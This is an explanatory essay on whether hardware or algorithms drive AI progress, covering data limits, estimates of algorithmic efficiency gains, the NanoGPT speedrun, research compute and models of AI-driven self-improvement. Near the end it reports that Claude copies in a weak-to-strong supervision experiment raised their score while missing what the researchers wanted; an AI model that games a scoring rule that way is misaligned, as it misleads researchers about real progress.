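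Computation, rather than data, was the limit at first. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that early developers usually had too little computation to go through their text more than once. At Chinchilla's ratio, the amount of text needed grows with the square root of the computation, so a hundred times Chinchilla's computation calls for ten times its text, and ten thousand times calls for a hundred times its text, or 140 trillion tokens. A company can buy more processors, but people may not have written enough text to train on. Sutton expected language models to keep improving with computation only "up to the limits of the Internet".

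Researchers now treat those limits as a practical problem. *High-Dimensional Statistics* lists how many times to repeat the data as an open question. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) examines how far extra computation can lower the loss when the text is fixed, and it distinguishes training runs limited by computation, by data and by the size of the model. Its method converts repeated or otherwise reused text into an equivalent amount of fresh text. For example, if a second reading of 1.4 trillion tokens were worth half as much as the first, two readings would count as 2.1 trillion. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the second reading would lower the loss by about 0.010 and double the training computation.

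Better data can partly replace more data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower with higher-quality text. Someone has to select that text or write a program to do it, so some of the saving in data comes from additional human design.

Computation can also produce data. A program that learns Go by playing against itself creates as many games as its hardware allows, and the rules determine who won. Reinforcement learning on mathematical problems works similarly, because a program can check the answers. For tasks like these, more hardware relieves a shortage of data. It helps much less when the machine has to wait for something to happen outside the computer. For example, it may take months to learn whether the machine's advice to a patient or a business was good, however fast the processor is.

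## Measuring how much progress came from hardware and how much from algorithms

Since 2012, developers have trained neural networks with more computation and data while also improving their methods. To isolate the effect of better methods, researchers choose a level of performance and compare how much computation developers needed to reach it in different years. They call the reduction algorithmic progress. This is like running a new chess program on an old computer. Estimates for neural networks range from less than a twofold reduction each year to about sixtyfold.

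### Effective computation

Suppose that developers at first need 10^20 FLOP to train a network to a certain error, and some years later need only 10^19. Their methods have become ten times as efficient. Suppose they also increase the computation used to train their largest networks from 10^20 FLOP to 10^22. With the old methods, they would need 10^23 FLOP to train a network as good as the new largest one. Researchers call this figure the network's effective computation. It has grown 1,000-fold, with a factor of 100 from more computation and a factor of 10 from better methods.

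Researchers usually divide the credit by counting factors of ten. Here computation increased by two factors of ten and better methods reduced the computation needed by one, so computation gets two-thirds of the credit. This calculation assumes that a tenfold saving on small training runs also holds on much larger ones, but nobody has trained a network with the old methods and 10^23 FLOP to check.

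### A digit recogniser from 1989

One experiment came close to changing only the methods. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. According to Chameleon Cloud's teaching notebooks, *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), people had set some of the parameters of earlier networks by hand. LeCun's network learned all 9,760 of its parameters from 7,291 16-by-16-pixel images. Training took three days on a workstation and used roughly 6 × 10^10 FLOP, about a nine-trillionth of what Chinchilla needed.

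In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and tried to improve it with what researchers had learned in the 33 years since. The original images seem to be lost, so he made substitutes from a later collection of digits. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test images, compared with 102 for the original. He then changed the methods in steps:

- Replacing the squared error with the −ln *p* loss that language models use gave 87 mistakes. The network now got every training image right, so it was partly memorising them.
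- A newer rule for choosing the size of each parameter update brought the number down to 72.
- Shifting the training images by up to a pixel, so that the network saw more variety, brought it down to 43.
- Switching off some units at random during training, along with using simpler units, brought it down to 32.

Modern methods therefore removed about 60 per cent of the mistakes with the same network and the same original images. Reading a digit took no extra computation. Training took almost four times as long, or nearly twelve days on the 1989 hardware. LeCun's team could have managed that, so their hardware was good enough for a much better program than they knew how to write.

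After that, Karpathy largely ran out of useful ideas for a network of this size. A small version of a newer design did worse than the 1989 layout, and many later inventions help only in much larger networks. He also tried training on about seven times as many images. The table gives the number of test mistakes.

| | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 | 54 |
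| Modern methods | 32 | 24 |

Better methods helped more than extra data, although a difference of eight mistakes could easily be due to chance. Karpathy thought that any further large improvement would need a bigger network, and that in 1989 the lack of a bigger computer would eventually have stopped him. His laptop trained the original network in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times as fast as the workstation.

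The experiment does not measure the computation saved. Measuring it would require knowing how much computation the 1989 methods need to get down to 32 mistakes, which they might never do.

### Image recognition and early language models

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI published the first well-known estimate of how much better algorithms had reduced the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They found that matching AlexNet's accuracy at recognising photographs took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. The computation required halved about every 16 months, which means it fell by a factor of 1.7 each year. Hardware that doubled in performance every two years would have improved only about elevenfold over the same period.

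*Algorithmic progress in language models* used more than 200 results from language models tested on two standard bodies of text from 2012 to 2023. Because the models differed in size, data and performance, the researchers fitted a scaling law that also allowed for improvement over time. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold reduction each year.

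The 95 per cent interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months, and differences within that range compound. Over ten years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 380 if it halved every 14 months, and by a factor of about 17 million if it halved every five months.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the total gain from better methods implied by the central estimate at about 22,000-fold. Training computation grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. Counted in factors of ten, computation contributed 7 and methods 4.3, so computation accounts for about 62 per cent of the progress.

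Most of that computation must have come from developers buying many more chips and running them for longer, rather than from better chips. Gundlach and colleagues count ten years of Moore's law as a factor of 32, which leaves a factor of about 300,000. Chips designed for neural networks improved faster than Moore's law, but not by enough to account for the rest. The share of progress credited to computation therefore includes the effect of a great deal of spending.

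The statistical model also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the biggest computers also had the best methods, the calculation could attribute the effect of one to the other. Anson Ho, the study's first author, discusses this problem in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho calls the argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". With newer data, the interval for the yearly saving widened to between 1.5 and 64 times.

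### Newer estimates

Estimates over longer periods are difficult because the tests wear out. Early models score almost nothing on a hard test, and later models all score nearly full marks on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests into a single scale, using the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when C = D. The fitted capabilities were 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. For a test with D = 2.1 and α = 2, the formula predicts scores of 27 per cent for GPT-4 and 75 per cent for GPT-5. A single number for capability is a simplification, since some models are better at programming and others at images, but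 the formula predicted most scores reasonably well.

Ho and colleagues separated methods from computation by writing capability as C = *k* log F + *b*, where F is training computation and *b* is the quality of the methods. Suppose that *b* rises by 0.4 in a year, and that ten times as much computation raises capability by 0.5. The year's improvement in methods then raises capability as much as multiplying computation by 10^(0.4/0.5), or about 6. If ten times as much computation raises capability by only 0.25, *k* is half as large and the equivalent factor is squared, to about 40.

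The researchers had to estimate *k* from only 12 models in Meta's Llama series. Their main result was a 6-fold saving per year, with a range of 2 to 50. Another statistical method gave 20, and direct comparisons between models gave about 10, with individual results from 2 to 400.

Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, compared models directly. For each level on an index of ten tests, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training computation than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. A weighted average of the lines implied that the computation needed to reach a given level fell about 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the median implied 16-fold.

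Individual lines ranged from 2 times a year to about 30,000. The steepest began with xAI's Grok 3, which took a great deal of computation to train. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with an estimated one-tenth or so of the computation, but training had not become ten times as efficient in that week. When a critic objected that such models were responsible for the result, Scher removed Grok 3 and another large model, and the average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. Scher's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

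### Why the estimates differ

The table shows estimates of how many times less training computation developers need each year. The last two rows are overall judgements that also take other work into account.

| Source | Performance measured | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition | 1.7 times | – |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Prediction of text | 2.8 times | 1.8–5.3 |
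| Ho and colleagues | 38 tests | 6 times | 2–50 |
| Scher | Mainly an index of ten tests | 20 times | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI | General capability | 10 times | 2–50 |

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. The 2024 study covered only training on text, whereas Scher's data also reflect later reinforcement learning and models that write out their reasoning. These techniques can reduce the computation needed to train a model but increase the computation needed to run it. For example, Scher compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training computation, but it wrote so many more tokens that it cost more to run.

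Some of the apparent savings also depend on uncounted computation. In distillation, developers train a small model to copy the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's performance with 3 per cent of its training computation. But developers have to train the larger model first, so researchers who count only the small model's computation credit algorithms with a saving that partly came from hardware.

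Distillation matters most for developers who are catching up, because they can train on a leading model's answers. They also know that the performance is achievable. Scher measured this kind of catching up and distinguished it from how fast better methods improve the leading models. Followers could therefore see a twentyfold saving even if the saving at the frontier is much smaller.

Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, each of a threefold or fourfold gain in efficiency per year. Two are for training and the third is for running a finished model, so they do not confirm one another.

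Researchers also disagree about how much of the saving comes from algorithms. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that it is misleading to call all progress not explained by increased computation "algorithmic progress", because much of it comes from better training data. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate some of it with other models.

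In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this by combining public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The developers of the 2025 collection had trained a program to predict which text would improve a model. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

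If the two savings multiplied, using both would cut computation about 44-fold. But Patel and Han measured a joint saving of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. The benefits of better data and better recipes therefore seem to overlap, at least in computation saved. Their models were also small, and small models may need more carefully chosen text because they have less room to store information. Choosing text is still human design, so a finding that data matter more than algorithms does not mean that hardware deserves more credit.

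### Savings that grow with scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart. If better methods cut the computation needed tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but Ho points out that the two designs are not very different. Better data could explain part of the gain. Another explanation, from Gundlach and colleagues, is that a few inventions save much more computation on large training runs than on small ones.

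They began by looking for the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold total. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Most of the newer components reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Together with the change to a newer type of network, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, though multiplying the separate reductions would give 21.7. Adding published estimates for inventions they had not tested raised the combined reduction only to a factor of about 76.

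Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. An LSTM, the usual type of network for language before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer, the type in nearly all current language models, lets each token draw directly on the tokens before it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

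The researchers extended these curves to the size of typical notable training runs in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP:

| Change | Saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's division of computation | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total, measured in orders of magnitude, and both save more computation in larger training runs. At 10^16 FLOP, all the changes together might reduce the computation needed by only a factor of 20 over the decade, less than the factor of 32 from Moore's law. A company with a large budget therefore gained far more from the same published ideas than a university group with a few processors.

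The large figures depend on a long extrapolation. The biggest LSTM had only about 20 million parameters, and the researchers extended its curve to training runs about 100,000 times larger, so a small error in the slope would change the result greatly. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. Even if the extrapolation is right, a factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 remains unexplained. But the rise from 8 to 29 was measured without extrapolation, and it is good evidence that the saving grows, at least at small sizes.

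When an algorithm's savings in computation grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method it is compared with. Suppose a developer invents nothing new and trains the same transformer design every year with more computation. Its efficiency appears to improve by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. If the comparison is with a simpler transformer, the advantage stays at a factor of two, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

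### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun measures improvements in programming on fixed hardware. Contestants race to train a network about the size of the smallest GPT-2 on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The network must reach a loss of 3.28, which means it typically assigns the correct next token a probability of about 4 per cent. Contestants can change the network's design and the training program, but not the source of the text.

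Karpathy's program from early 2024 took 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants had cut the time to three minutes by January 2025 and to two minutes 20 seconds later that year. Among many other changes, they used a new rule for updating parameters, shortcuts that let signals skip layers, and less precise arithmetic in the final layer. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 people up to March 2026, when the record was 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). The latest reported time, from June 2026, is 77.34 seconds. Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), which relays a social-media post, credits it to a group using AI for AI research.

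The processors were the same throughout, so the speedup in training, about 35 times in two years, came from better programming. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach 2026) found that nearly all of the gain up to then came from doing fewer operations. Using the processors more fully contributed only about a factor of 1.1, partly because Karpathy's program already used them well.

The yearly rate depends on the starting date. From May 2024 to March 2026, the time fell about 6.5-fold a year. Gundlach instead counts from 2019, because Karpathy's program reproduced a model from that year, and gets 1.6-fold a year. Gundlach's rate is a reasonable measure of the field's progress since GPT-2, because the contestants could use everything researchers had published in between, but it is less useful for predicting the next record.

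The contest also rewards tricks that work only at this size. Its founder, Keller Jordan, has warned that some of the changes probably won't help larger models, and METR notes that training such a small network probably differs a lot from training one with more than 100 billion parameters. When contestants tried their methods on a network of 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were slightly smaller.

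Gundlach also worked out why training the largest GPT-2 became cheaper. It cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy trained an equivalent for $672 in 2024. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 10, needing fewer operations for a factor of about 3, and keeping the processors busier for the remaining factor of a little over 2. The estimates for 2019 could be wrong by a factor of four, so the last figure might be close to 1. This division works fairly well because the model's size and performance stay the same.

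### Dividing the credit between methods and machines

For the leading models, size and performance both change. Suppose new methods cut the computation needed by a factor of 20 on a small machine and 3,000 on a machine a million times larger, roughly the pattern Gundlach and colleagues infer. The table gives the effective computation for each combination of methods and machine, counting the old methods on the small machine as 1.

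| | Small machine | Large machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 1 | 1 million |
| New methods | 20 | 3 billion |

Together, the large machine and the new methods increase developers' effective computation by a factor of 3 billion, or about 9.5 factors of ten. If we add the machine first, it accounts for 6 factors of ten and the methods account for 3.5, or 37 per cent of the total. If we add the methods first, they account for only 1.3, or 14 per cent.

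Both calculations are correct. The separate improvements from hardware and methods would multiply to 20 million, so a further factor of 150 appears only when developers have both. Splitting that factor evenly would give methods 25 per cent of the total credit, but no experiment could show that an even split is right.

We can still measure what each change would achieve alone. The new methods would give a factor of 20 on the small machine, and the large machine would give a factor of a million with the old methods, both far short of 3 billion.

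In some cases, even the effective computation is undefined. Patel and Han argue that many improvements in model design were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible. A technique that stops the numbers in a network from growing out of control may save no computation on a small network, but training a large one may fail without it. In that case, no amount of computation would let the old methods match the new ones.

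## Whether finding better algorithms itself takes hardware

Estimates of algorithmic progress separate hardware from methods, but researchers also need hardware to find better methods. Stockfish's developers, for example, needed it to run test games. If most improvements require large experiments, a shortage of good programs is partly a shortage of computers, but if people can find most improvements on small machines, programming is a separate limit.

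### Ideas that suit the machines

Hardware can also determine which methods researchers take seriously. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available machines and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

One of her examples is Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable computer called the Analytical Engine in 1837. He never built it, partly because it was hard to make the parts precisely enough. A century later, when engineers had vacuum tubes to build with, they had to rediscover several of his ideas.

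Progress in neural networks was similarly delayed until suitable hardware was available. Ordinary processors fetch numbers from memory through a single channel and handle instructions more or less in sequence, so they are poorly suited to the millions of multiplications a network needs. Graphics processors are much better at this work. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors. Researchers were lucky that people who wanted better video games had already paid for the development of these chips.

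Hooker thinks that specialised chips make it harder for unusual ideas to succeed. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that customers already use. Her example is capsule networks, a computer vision design meant to handle rotated objects better. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that had made standard networks fast. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about language models. Manufacturers now tune chips for transformers, which could put researchers off alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model repeatedly refines a whole passage.

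Computers built with any of these chips are universal in Turing's sense, so they can run any of the methods given enough time and storage. But if one method runs a hundred times slower than another, researchers may give up on it before they find out how good it is.

Hooker concedes that there are few cases to learn from, and that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Capsule networks, for example, might have failed on other hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that algorithms also influence hardware, because researchers who write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available help create a market for those chips.

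### The computation behind published improvements

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to measure how much hardware researchers use to find better methods. He listed 36 improvements that went into training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models whose developers had published their methods. For each improvement, he added up the computation used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

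Some important ideas required very little computation to develop. All the experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/15,000 of the computation used to train Chinchilla, and ran on one machine with eight graphics processors. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no computation, often because they did the same arithmetic more efficiently, so checking them required no long training run. Such improvements could still require a lot of hardware for a short time. Researchers developed ZeRO, a way of dividing a model among many processors, on hardware nearly 600 times as fast as the transformer team's.

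Barnett found that researchers could have made about half of the improvements with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight Nvidia H100 processors. However, excluding improvements that needed almost no computation, the total used per improvement grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continued, a typical improvement in 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP, more than it took to train Chinchilla.

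These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, so researchers used more computation than Barnett counted. They may not have needed all of it, since a team with fewer processors would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its released models, and most of the rest went into experiments.

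The transformer shows why a discovery made with little hardware can still lead to research that needs much more. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so a team with eight processors could discover that it worked, but measuring how valuable it would become required training much larger models.

### Substitutes and complements

A laboratory with limited computation could hire more researchers to design smaller experiments and choose them more carefully. In that case, researchers and computation are substitutes. But if the new researchers mainly produce more ideas that need large tests, those tests will be delayed until processors are free, and the two are complements.

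Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computation. A laboratory that keeps its costs as low as possible will then use σ per cent more computation per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A common formula for research output R, giving equal weight to computation C and labour L, is:

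R = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Let C, L and R all start at 1, and suppose the laboratory gets ten times as much research labour but no more computation. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1, and output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5, and output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3. The gap widens as labour increases. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of C × L.)

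| Research labour, with computation fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, adding researchers can never quite double the laboratory's output, whereas with an elasticity of 2 it can increase output without limit. The difference would matter a great deal if AI systems could do the researchers' work, because a company could then increase its research labour a thousandfold much more easily than its stock of chips.

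### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computation became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The size of that response gave an estimate of 2.58, which implies that researchers and computation are strong substitutes.

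They then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments grow with the leading models. A laboratory with ten times as much computation for research can run no more full-sized experiments than before if its best model also takes ten times as much to train. When they counted full-sized experiments instead of raw computation, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would make the two inputs perfect complements, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

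The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they took a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They therefore assumed that the number of full-sized experiments was constant, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that implies nine times as much computation for experiments as for final training runs, though the two figures may not cover the same things.

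The first estimate is also shaky, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computation differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but this one moved the estimate below 1, where extra researchers eventually stop helping. The new estimate is close enough to 1 that the true value could be on either side.

### Whether software progress could sustain itself

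In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that AI systems capable of doing AI research might keep speeding up their own progress with a fixed number of chips. A better algorithm would let the same chips run more of these systems, or better ones, which would then find the next improvement. Each improvement would presumably be harder to find than the last, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Progress would speed up only if the research effort grew faster than the difficulty.

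Suppose AI systems do all the research and take a year to double the efficiency of their own software. They can now do twice as much research. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much effort as the last, the second will take nine months and the third less than seven. Without a limit on efficiency, this pattern would fit endless doublings into four years. If each doubling takes three times as much effort as the last, the second will take 18 months and the third 27, so progress will slow down. Efficiency does have a limit, because no task can be done with zero computation. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore also modelled how far software is from its limits.

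This example assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. If they need experiments and the elasticity is below 1, they will soon be waiting for processors. Whitfill and Wu show that in this case progress can keep accelerating only if improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better. They consider that implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then produce the same acceleration without any AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer model of the feedback, leaves out computation for experiments, though it acknowledges that this could be a bottleneck.

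Progress could also stall because AI systems are better at improving some parts of the software than others. If half of a training run's computation goes into a process they can improve and half into one they can't, reducing the first half to zero would only double efficiency. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a processor's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

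Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback would have to be, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale based on Ho and colleagues' method. They multiplied three quantities:

- The return to research. The efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research had both been growing about threefold a year, so they took 1 per cent more research effort to produce 1 per cent more efficiency in the long run.
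- The effect of efficiency on capability. A tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the index, which enters their calculation as 6.5 points per natural-log unit.
- The effect of capability on research. This is the increase in research effort from each extra point, which nobody has measured properly.

Progress sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. Since the known quantities are 1 and 6.5, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a roughly fourfold gain. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They conclude that the feedback is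 probably too weak to sustain progress at present but is getting stronger.

Their answer is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress, though. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and research inputs still grew threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7 per cent, which the rough figure of 9 per cent would exceed. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation spent on running coding systems internally rose a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

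### Programs that AI systems write

AI systems that write code already let companies substitute hardware for programmers' work. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's own software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

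OpenAI has published a chart of its researchers' spending on coding systems. According to Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. That would pay for four hours of human work at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumes when it compares people with AI systems. Turing expected the programming to take sixty workers fifty years, mostly because of the volume of code to write, and a company can now pay for computation to do a good deal of that writing.

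Computation is especially useful when a machine can check the result. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small network and asks it to make the program faster while still passing every correctness check. The model can rewrite and time the code any number of times. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. This process resembles Levin's search, except that the model starts with very good guesses and does not have to try every program.

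AI systems did less well in METR's experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that METR gave six models a program that had already been through dozens of record-breaking improvements, and let each model spend up to $10,000. The models found only small further gains.

The two results are compatible. A program that one person can make four times as fast in an afternoon must have had plenty of obvious faults, whereas the contestants had already removed such faults from the speedrun program. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI system to a robot that helps to pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. Harder improvements take people a lot of work too. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain in the speedrun took about 16 hours.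 The total speedup of 33 times equals about 350 such gains, which would take some 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Two leading contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

### Writing code and knowing what to try

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it judged that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. It also found that the model did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research due to AI. Both findings are consistent with AI writing most of the code, because the gain from removing one part of an engineer's work depends on how much of the total it was, as with Brooks's accidental difficulties.

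The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, which experiments to run and which results to believe. Anthropic has tested Claude on some of this. In one experiment, copies of Claude worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, but the copies designed all the experiments. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. However, the successful method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The copies were good at raising their score, but the score was an imperfect measure of what the researchers wanted.

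Anthropic also tested judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the answers with what the researcher did. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. The increase is some evidence of improvement, because the moments were the same for every model. But the 64 per cent figure does not show that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly.

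Anthropic still thinks humans are better at choosing problems and recognising dead ends. Its evidence suggests that computation now replaces much of the labour of programming and a smaller part of the knowledge. When AI systems run the experiments, the work takes almost no human time but still requires processors.

### Short of ideas or short of chips

People who work on AI disagree about whether hardware or better algorithms are now scarce. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that the field was returning to an "age of research" after several years of companies mainly making their models bigger. He thought researchers needed some computation to test an idea, but not necessarily the largest amount ever used, and pointed out that AlexNet had needed only two graphics processors. Barnett's figure for the transformer supports him. Yann LeCun, whose team built the 1989 digit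 reader, goes further, and thinks that language models will not reach human-level intelligence at any size and that the field needs machines that learn how the physical world works.

Anthropic puts more weight on resources. It grants that further progress might require a new idea as important as the transformer, but says such ideas arrive years apart. In between, it says, most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and a laboratory's speed at this depends mostly on its tools and how many experiments it can run. Anthropic also thinks the supply of chips and electricity could hold progress back, though it doubts that progress will stall. Money alone may not fix a shortage quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

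Sutskever and Anthropic could both be right, because a laboratory can be short of both good ideas and the processors to test them. If ideas and processors are complements, relieving one shortage soon makes the other worse.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computation, and with both. In the equal-weights formula, doubling the researchers would raise output by 33 per cent if the elasticity were 0.5 and by 46 per cent if it were 2, and few managers could tell those apart. Asking about ten times as many researchers would distinguish the two cases much better, but no manager has ever seen a research staff grow tenfold while its computers stayed the same.
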